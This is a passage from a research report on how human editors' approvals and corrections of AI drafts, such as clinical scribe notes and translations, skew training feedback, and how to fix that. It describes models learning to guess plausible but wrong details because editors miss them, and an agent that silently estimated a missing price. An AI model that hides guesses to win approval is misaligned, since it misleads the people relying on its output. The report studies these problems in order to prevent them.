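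Much of this unsupported content may be correct and useful to the next doctor. A rater who treated it all as error would reject most of what good doctors write, and a model trained on those ratings might leave out follow-up plans. The InstructGPT paper raises a similar concern about a model that refuses innocuous requests. The proposed instruction is meant to limit the problem by allowing "could not verify" and counting a gap as a fault when the source contains the answer.

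Raters will also disagree, even with detailed guidance. The contractors who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other about 73% of the time. An instruction that makes all raters slightly too harsh on detail could do more damage than this disagreement, because it would push the model in the same direction every time.

### Testing the role and the instruction together

A two-by-two experiment could show whether an instruction removes the effect of expecting to edit. Researchers would tell half of the raters that they will correct and sign whichever draft they choose, and tell the rest that someone else will use the chosen draft unedited. Within each half, some raters would answer the ordinary question "Which draft is better?" and others would follow the sample instruction. Random assignment would make the four groups comparable.

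The editors would have to edit at least some of the drafts they chose, or they would soon stop expecting to edit them. All four groups would need the source and the same minimum time for each pair. Otherwise, the longer instruction might work only by slowing people down, a possibility that Tao and colleagues' experiment does not rule out.

The researchers would build the drafts themselves so they would know where the errors were. In the main pairs, one draft would be complete but contain a plausible error, and the other would be accurate but have a marked gap. The error should be serious enough that the accurate draft is clearly better for someone who uses a draft unedited. In a second set of pairs, both drafts would be accurate and one would be more complete. A good instruction would make raters choose the faulty draft less often in the main pairs without making them choose the more complete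 draft less often in the second set.

The results for the main pairs might look like this, with invented numbers for the share of raters who choose the complete draft with the error:

| | Ordinary question | Sample instruction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expects to edit | 65% | 45% |
| Only judges | 55% | 42% |

Expecting to edit adds ten percentage points with the ordinary question but only three with the sample instruction, so the instruction has removed most of the workflow's effect. If the right-hand column showed 45% and 35% instead, the instruction would have made all raters more careful about accuracy without reducing the workflow's effect.

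An experiment like this would have to be large. Detecting the initial difference between 65% and 55% takes about 370 choices per group, with the usual 80% chance of detecting a real effect and 5% risk of a false alarm. Detecting the drop from ten points to three takes about 1,550 per group. If each person judged 20 pairs, each of the four groups would need at least 78 people, and probably many more, because one person's choices tend to resemble each other.

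Once a choice is locked in, raters would list the faults they had noticed. If an editor saw the wrong dose and still chose that draft, they accepted the error for the sake of completeness or convenience, which would support the claim that the workflow changes preferences. If they didn't see it, that would support the claim that editors miss plausible errors. Preferably, raters would be asked for only a random share of pairs, because people who expect to list faults may start looking harder for them.

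The researchers could then train a separate copy of the same model on each group's choices and check the copies' new drafts against their sources. If the copy trained on editors' answers to the ordinary question made plausible errors more often than the copy trained on judges' answers, the workflow would have affected the model as well as the raters. Comparing the two copies trained on choices made under the sample instruction would show whether better instructions prevent the effect on the model.

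## What else could be changed besides the instructions?

A developer can change the software that editors and raters use, or change how their work becomes training data. Software changes have had mixed results so far. Highlighting doubtful words led translators to fix somewhat more serious errors, but people using a clearer display missed as many errors as before, and raters with AI help repeated more of the AI's mistakes. Changes to the data look more promising in theory because they don't all depend on editors becoming more careful, but nobody seems to have tested them on real edits or approvals.

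### Highlighting likely errors

Highlights are meant to reduce missed errors by directing an editor's attention. Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *QE4PE*, tested them with 42 professional translators. Of these, 24 edited machine translations from English into Italian or Dutch, and the others prepared the highlights or rated the results. The texts were biomedical abstracts and social media posts, and each editor worked in one of four conditions:

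- no highlights
- highlights on words that at least two of three other translators had changed
- highlights from a program trained on errors that people had marked
- highlights on words the translation model itself was uncertain about

The researchers also planted 13 serious errors, for example by turning "no significant differences" into "significant differences". Translators who saw highlights edited 16% to 20% more of these errors than those who didn't.

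The effect of highlights on speed depended on the text. With highlights, two-thirds of the translators were up to twice as slow on the biomedical texts as they were later without them, but the same proportion were up to three times as fast on the social media posts. The researchers suspect that translators stopped to look up highlighted medical terms but could fix problems of style quickly. Checking a highlighted dose in a clinical note is probably more like checking a medical term than fixing a problem of style.

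Highlights also changed how much translators edited, but the effect differed by language. Translators working into Italian changed 12% to 16% of the text with highlights and 5% without, while those working into Dutch changed 9% to 11% with highlights and 14% without. The reason is unclear, because each condition had only three translators per language. But a developer who rewarded a model for needing fewer edits would have concluded that the same Italian drafts were more than twice as bad with highlights as without.

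Most translators said the highlights hadn't helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, and ratings of overall quality hardly differed between conditions. The researchers could detect the benefit only because they knew where the planted errors were.

Only the highlights based on the model's uncertainty covered all 13 planted errors. This may overstate how well the method works, because the model hadn't written those errors and could easily have been uncertain about words it wouldn't have chosen. If a scribe is confident about a wrong dose, these highlights won't mark it.

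### Showing what the AI assumed

Another approach is to list the guesses that went into an output. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied an AI agent that browses the web to carry out tasks. In their first experiment, people used it to calculate what a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. In six of twelve completed attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it, much as a scribe might guess a follow-up plan that it couldn't hear. Only three of the six users noticed.

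The researchers then designed a display that listed the assumptions the agent had made and the task's requirements, with each requirement marked as met, unknown or contradicted. Each item linked to the relevant step in the agent's work. Twelve employees of a large technology company judged four answers with the ordinary display and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary display | Requirements and assumptions |
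| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct verdicts | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

Accuracy differed by two verdicts out of 48. The published averages imply that both came from correct answers that people no longer rejected. Participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so their detection rate stayed at 54%, but they were more confident in the errors they missed.

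The check marks may have contributed to this. The researchers wrote the lists by hand from the agent's account of its work, so a requirement got a green check mark even when the agent had wrongly reported it as met. A scribe's display could likewise show a check mark next to "follow-up plan" when the plan was a guess.

Twelve participants are too few to rule out a useful improvement. They could also search the web themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the displays. Still, a reward based on checking time would have increased in this study even though participants caught no more errors.

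### AI help for the person who checks

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions with known answers. Some questions were about whether an AI agent's plan was safe, and others tested factual knowledge or reasoning.

Some raters worked alone. Others saw up to three possible answers from Anthropic's Sonnet, in random order, with a short reason for each. A third group used Google's Gemini, which divided the question into parts and filled in the answers it was confident about. The researchers took the most common answer among three raters as the group's verdict.

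| Share of verdicts that were correct, without → with help | Sonnet's suggested answers | Gemini's filled-in parts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All questions | 62.5% → 61.7% | 62.5% → 64.5% |
| Questions the AI model got wrong | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |
| Questions the AI model got right | 7.3 points higher | 11.5 points higher |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but people who had help corrected far fewer of the AI's errors, so their preference data would tend to confirm its mistakes.

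Gemini's help was close to an edit-and-approve workflow. It filled in 96% of the parts on a set of questions about cultural knowledge, so raters mostly reviewed its answers. Sonnet's help included a list of possible answers. When the answer Sonnet ranked first was wrong but another on the list was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time in one set of questions and 16% in another. They couldn't see which answer was ranked first, so they weren't simply following Sonnet's ranking.

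The researchers didn't design these comparisons to establish cause and effect, so other differences between the groups could explain part of the gap. The AI errors in the table come from the models' separate answers to the same questions, not from the advice each rater saw. On two sets of questions, the models could search the web when writing those answers but not when helping raters.

Other forms of help might work better. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) found that the simple aids they tested had no overall advantage, but in one experiment, showing arguments for both possible answers made people more accurate when the model was wrong. Shi and colleagues suggest showing evidence without the AI's verdict, or asking for the person's judgement before showing any advice. For instance, a scribe could play the ten seconds of the recording where the doctor mentions the dose and leave the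 comparison to the doctor.

### AI judges in place of people

An AI judge doesn't have to finish the note, so it has no editing work to save. But Fox and colleagues found that AI judges are much worse at noticing omissions than false statements, so a model trained only on these judges' verdicts might learn to leave things out, which is the opposite of what people fear from editors.

The researchers tried five ways of fixing this:

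- asking the judge to check for completeness as well as accuracy
- asking for a score instead of a yes or no
- combining eight answers instead of using one
- rewording the instructions
- having an optimisation program rewrite the prompt

None of the judges worked well enough to use. For example, those that gave yes-or-no answers about both accuracy and completeness flagged 40% to 42% of the notes that had an omission, but also 32% of the complete notes.

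A different procedure worked better. The judge first lists the facts in the transcript and then checks whether each one is in the note. The researchers tested this as a series of separate steps and as a single prompt that gave the model room to reason:

| | Separate steps | Single prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notes with an omission that it flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Complete notes that it wrongly flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
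| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |

The more expensive version identifies the missing fact, while the cheaper one gives only a score. Both miss most omissions. The version with separate steps flagged none of the 57 cases in which a fact was missing from its proper place but appeared elsewhere in the note.

How the judge combines its findings also matters. One missing allergy barely changes a note's score when that score is an average over about 38 facts. In a test on 131 notes with omissions, the average score caught 7.6% of them. Flagging any note that lacked a critical fact caught 20.6%, with the same verdicts and the same rate of false alarms. A developer who trains on an average quality score could miss dangerous errors in the same way.

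The researchers had planted these omissions. On 261 notes from commercial scribes, false alarms rose to 22.4% for the separate steps and 44.2% for the single prompt. After they reset the single prompt's threshold using real notes, it caught 32.2% of notes with a known omission and wrongly flagged 5.2% of the others. That could help a hospital choose which notes a person checks, but it is not accurate enough to replace that person.

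### One person edits, another rates

The most direct way to deal with a preference for easily fixed drafts is to collect preferences from someone who doesn't have to fix them. The doctor would edit and sign the note as usual, while someone else with access to the recording compared the original drafts using the sample instruction. The developer could still learn from the doctor's corrections but would ignore the doctor's unedited approvals and choices between drafts.

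Researchers already separate editing from rating when they evaluate edited text. In *QE4PE*, translators who hadn't edited the texts rated the original and edited versions. No one seems to have compared models trained on feedback from separate raters with models trained on editors' own choices.

A separate rater could still favour thorough notes even when they contain more errors, as reviewers of Suki's scribe may have done. The rater might also reject correct details that only the doctor could have known.

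If hiring a second person costs too much, the doctor could rate old drafts on another day. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers whether people's working conditions shift their judgements and whether those shifts carry over into the trained model. If so, the doctor might judge differently without a queue of notes to sign. But someone who edits drafts every day may still read them as an editor when rating.

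### Planting known errors

A developer could plant errors in some drafts to measure each editor's detection rate, which shows how much trust to place in the text that the editor leaves unchanged. Suppose a share q of claims is wrong and an editor catches a share d of the wrong ones without changing any correct claims. The chance that an unchanged claim is wrong is then

q(1 − d) / (1 − q·d)

If 30% of claims are wrong and the editor catches 30% of those, an unchanged claim still has a 23% chance of being wrong. If the editor catches 80%, the chance falls to 8%. When an editor who catches a share d of wrong claims leaves a claim alone, the odds that it is wrong are multiplied by 1 − d, so a natural measure of the evidence is −ln(1 − d). By that measure, text left unchanged by an editor who catches 80% of wrong claims should count about 4.5 times as much as text left unchanged by one who catches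 30%. This weighting would matter most for methods such as imitation and SALT, which make unchanged text more likely.

Parts of this idea already exist. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes mixing preselected questions into an annotator's tasks, using the answers to estimate the annotator's quality, and basing pay on that estimate. Using planted errors in drafts to weight an editor's feedback seems to be untested.

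The alternative is to estimate reliability without known answers. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) estimates it from how raters agree with one another. Standard DPO treats a 3–2 vote like a 5–0 vote, whereas their version gives a unanimous pair up to twice the weight of an evenly split one. They report better results than with standard methods. But if five doctors all overlook the same wrong abbreviation and vote the same way, their error gets full weight.

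Checking whether people give the same answer when they repeat a task has the same weakness. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) finds that this can reveal more about an annotator's quality than comparing their work with an expert's. But a doctor who misses the same abbreviation every time is still consistent. Planted errors avoid this problem because the developer knows the right answer.

They can also show why people miss errors. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) analyses 71 reviews of coding agents' work that contained a planted defect. In 35 reviews, people produced evidence that could have revealed the defect, but in five of those they didn't realise what it meant. Better tools might help people who never looked in the right place, but the reviewers in those five cases probably needed more knowledge or more time to think.

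Estimating each editor's detection rate takes many planted errors. If the true rate is 30%, measuring it to within 10 percentage points takes about 80, and each kind of error needs its own estimate. An editor who sees 20 notes a day, with one planted error in every 20 notes, would need 80 working days for a single kind. Pooling editors would be much faster. *PEBS* (2026) adjusts reward models for individual raters with a compromise that pulls each rater's estimate towards the group's. The same approach could work for detection rates.

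Planted errors must also resemble the model's own, because crude ones would make editors look more careful than they are. Fox and colleagues saw false alarms shift on real notes, which shows that a measure set using artificial errors can transfer badly. A bigger danger is that a planted error could reach a patient. The software would have to point out any planted errors the doctor missed before the note entered the record. Alternatively, the developer could use old notes, though doctors may read them differently.

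### Weighting edits by severity

If the developer scores errors by the number of words an editor changes, a wrong dose counts for far less than a missing paragraph. The developer could instead penalize each error according to the harm it would do, as translation researchers already do when they evaluate systems. Using such penalties to train a model on editors' corrections is still untested.

Severity weights alone may not be enough, though. In the follow-up plan example, where a wrong plan did 30 minutes' worth of harm and a missing one did 5, the average penalties with a 30% error rate and a 30% detection rate would be:

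| What the reward counts | Guessed plan | Marked gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Words changed | 0.3 × 0.3 × 12 = 1.08 | 12 |
| Severity of corrected faults | 0.3 × 0.3 × 30 = 2.7 | 5 |
| Severity divided by detection rate | 2.7 / 0.3 = 9 | 5 |

Severity weights bring the two penalties closer, but guessing still has the lower one because editors miss most wrong guesses. The marked gap has the lower penalty only after the developer divides each penalty by the detection rate, which makes up for the missed errors on average. The developer could estimate that rate by planting errors and counting how many the editors catch. If the developer overestimated it at 60%, the penalty for guessing would be 4.5 and the model would again do better by guessing.

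Each kind of error needs its own weight. At the rates from the children's emergency trial, each corrected abbreviation would count 3.7 times and each removed addition 1.2 times. Weighting can't adjust for a kind of error that editors never catch, because there are no corrections to scale up.

Someone must also decide how severe each fault is. When Fox and colleagues had two AI models grade clinical details without a written guide, the models' agreement was 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With a guide, a different pair of models reached 0.66 on a different set. A clinician outside the study used the guide to grade 12 findings, agreeing on nine and differing by one grade on the other three. This suggests that severity grades can be consistent enough to use, but it doesn't show how many points to deduct for a dangerous error.

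### Using errors that come to light later

Some missed errors are caught later, for example when a pharmacist questions a dose or another doctor amends the note. The developer could link that correction to the original draft and train on the signed note as the rejected text and the amended note as the chosen one. For the wrong Keppra dose, this would teach the model that the dose was wrong, which the original edit did not.

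This idea is also untested, and it would produce few examples. Suppose 500 of 10,000 signed notes contain a serious missed error and 5% of those errors are later discovered. The developer would get 25 corrections, perhaps months later. The sample would also be skewed, since pharmacists check doses but have little reason to question a patient's family history. A developer therefore shouldn't treat a note as correct just because nobody has amended it.

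Errors found later might be more useful for deciding which errors to plant in test drafts. If pharmacists keep finding confused drug names, the developer can plant similar errors and measure how often doctors notice them.

### What the changes would cost

These costs are hard to compare exactly because some fall on the developer and others on the doctor. The table uses simple assumptions where no study gives a figure.

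| Change | Main cost | Tested so far? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highlighting | Up to twice the editing time on difficult texts | Yes, with translators |
| Requirements and assumptions | Building accurate lists, which researchers wrote by hand | Yes, with 12 people |
| AI help for raters | Running the model, and sometimes longer rating times | Yes, but without a design that could show cause |
| AI judge that lists facts | $0.046 to $0.45 per note | Yes, for detecting omissions |
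| Separate rater | About 21 minutes of a rater's time per pair of notes | Not for training on editors' feedback |
| Planted errors | About 80 errors per editor for each kind, plus safeguards | Not for weighting editors' feedback |
| Severity weights | About 3 hours to grade the edits in 200 notes, at 15 seconds per edit | Not for training on editors' corrections |
| Errors found later | Linking records and waiting for errors to surface | No |

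For the 7,545 notes in the UC Davis pilot, the cheaper AI judge would cost about $350 and the more expensive one about $3,400. Having separate raters compare 500 pairs of notes would take 175 hours of clinicians' time, but the developer could use those ratings to train a reward model that scores many more drafts.

Severity weights are probably the easiest change to make to the data because the edits already exist. Planting 80 errors would add only about 72 minutes of correction for an editor who catches 30% of them and spends 3 minutes fixing each one. Most of the work would be in writing realistic errors and making sure none reaches a patient.
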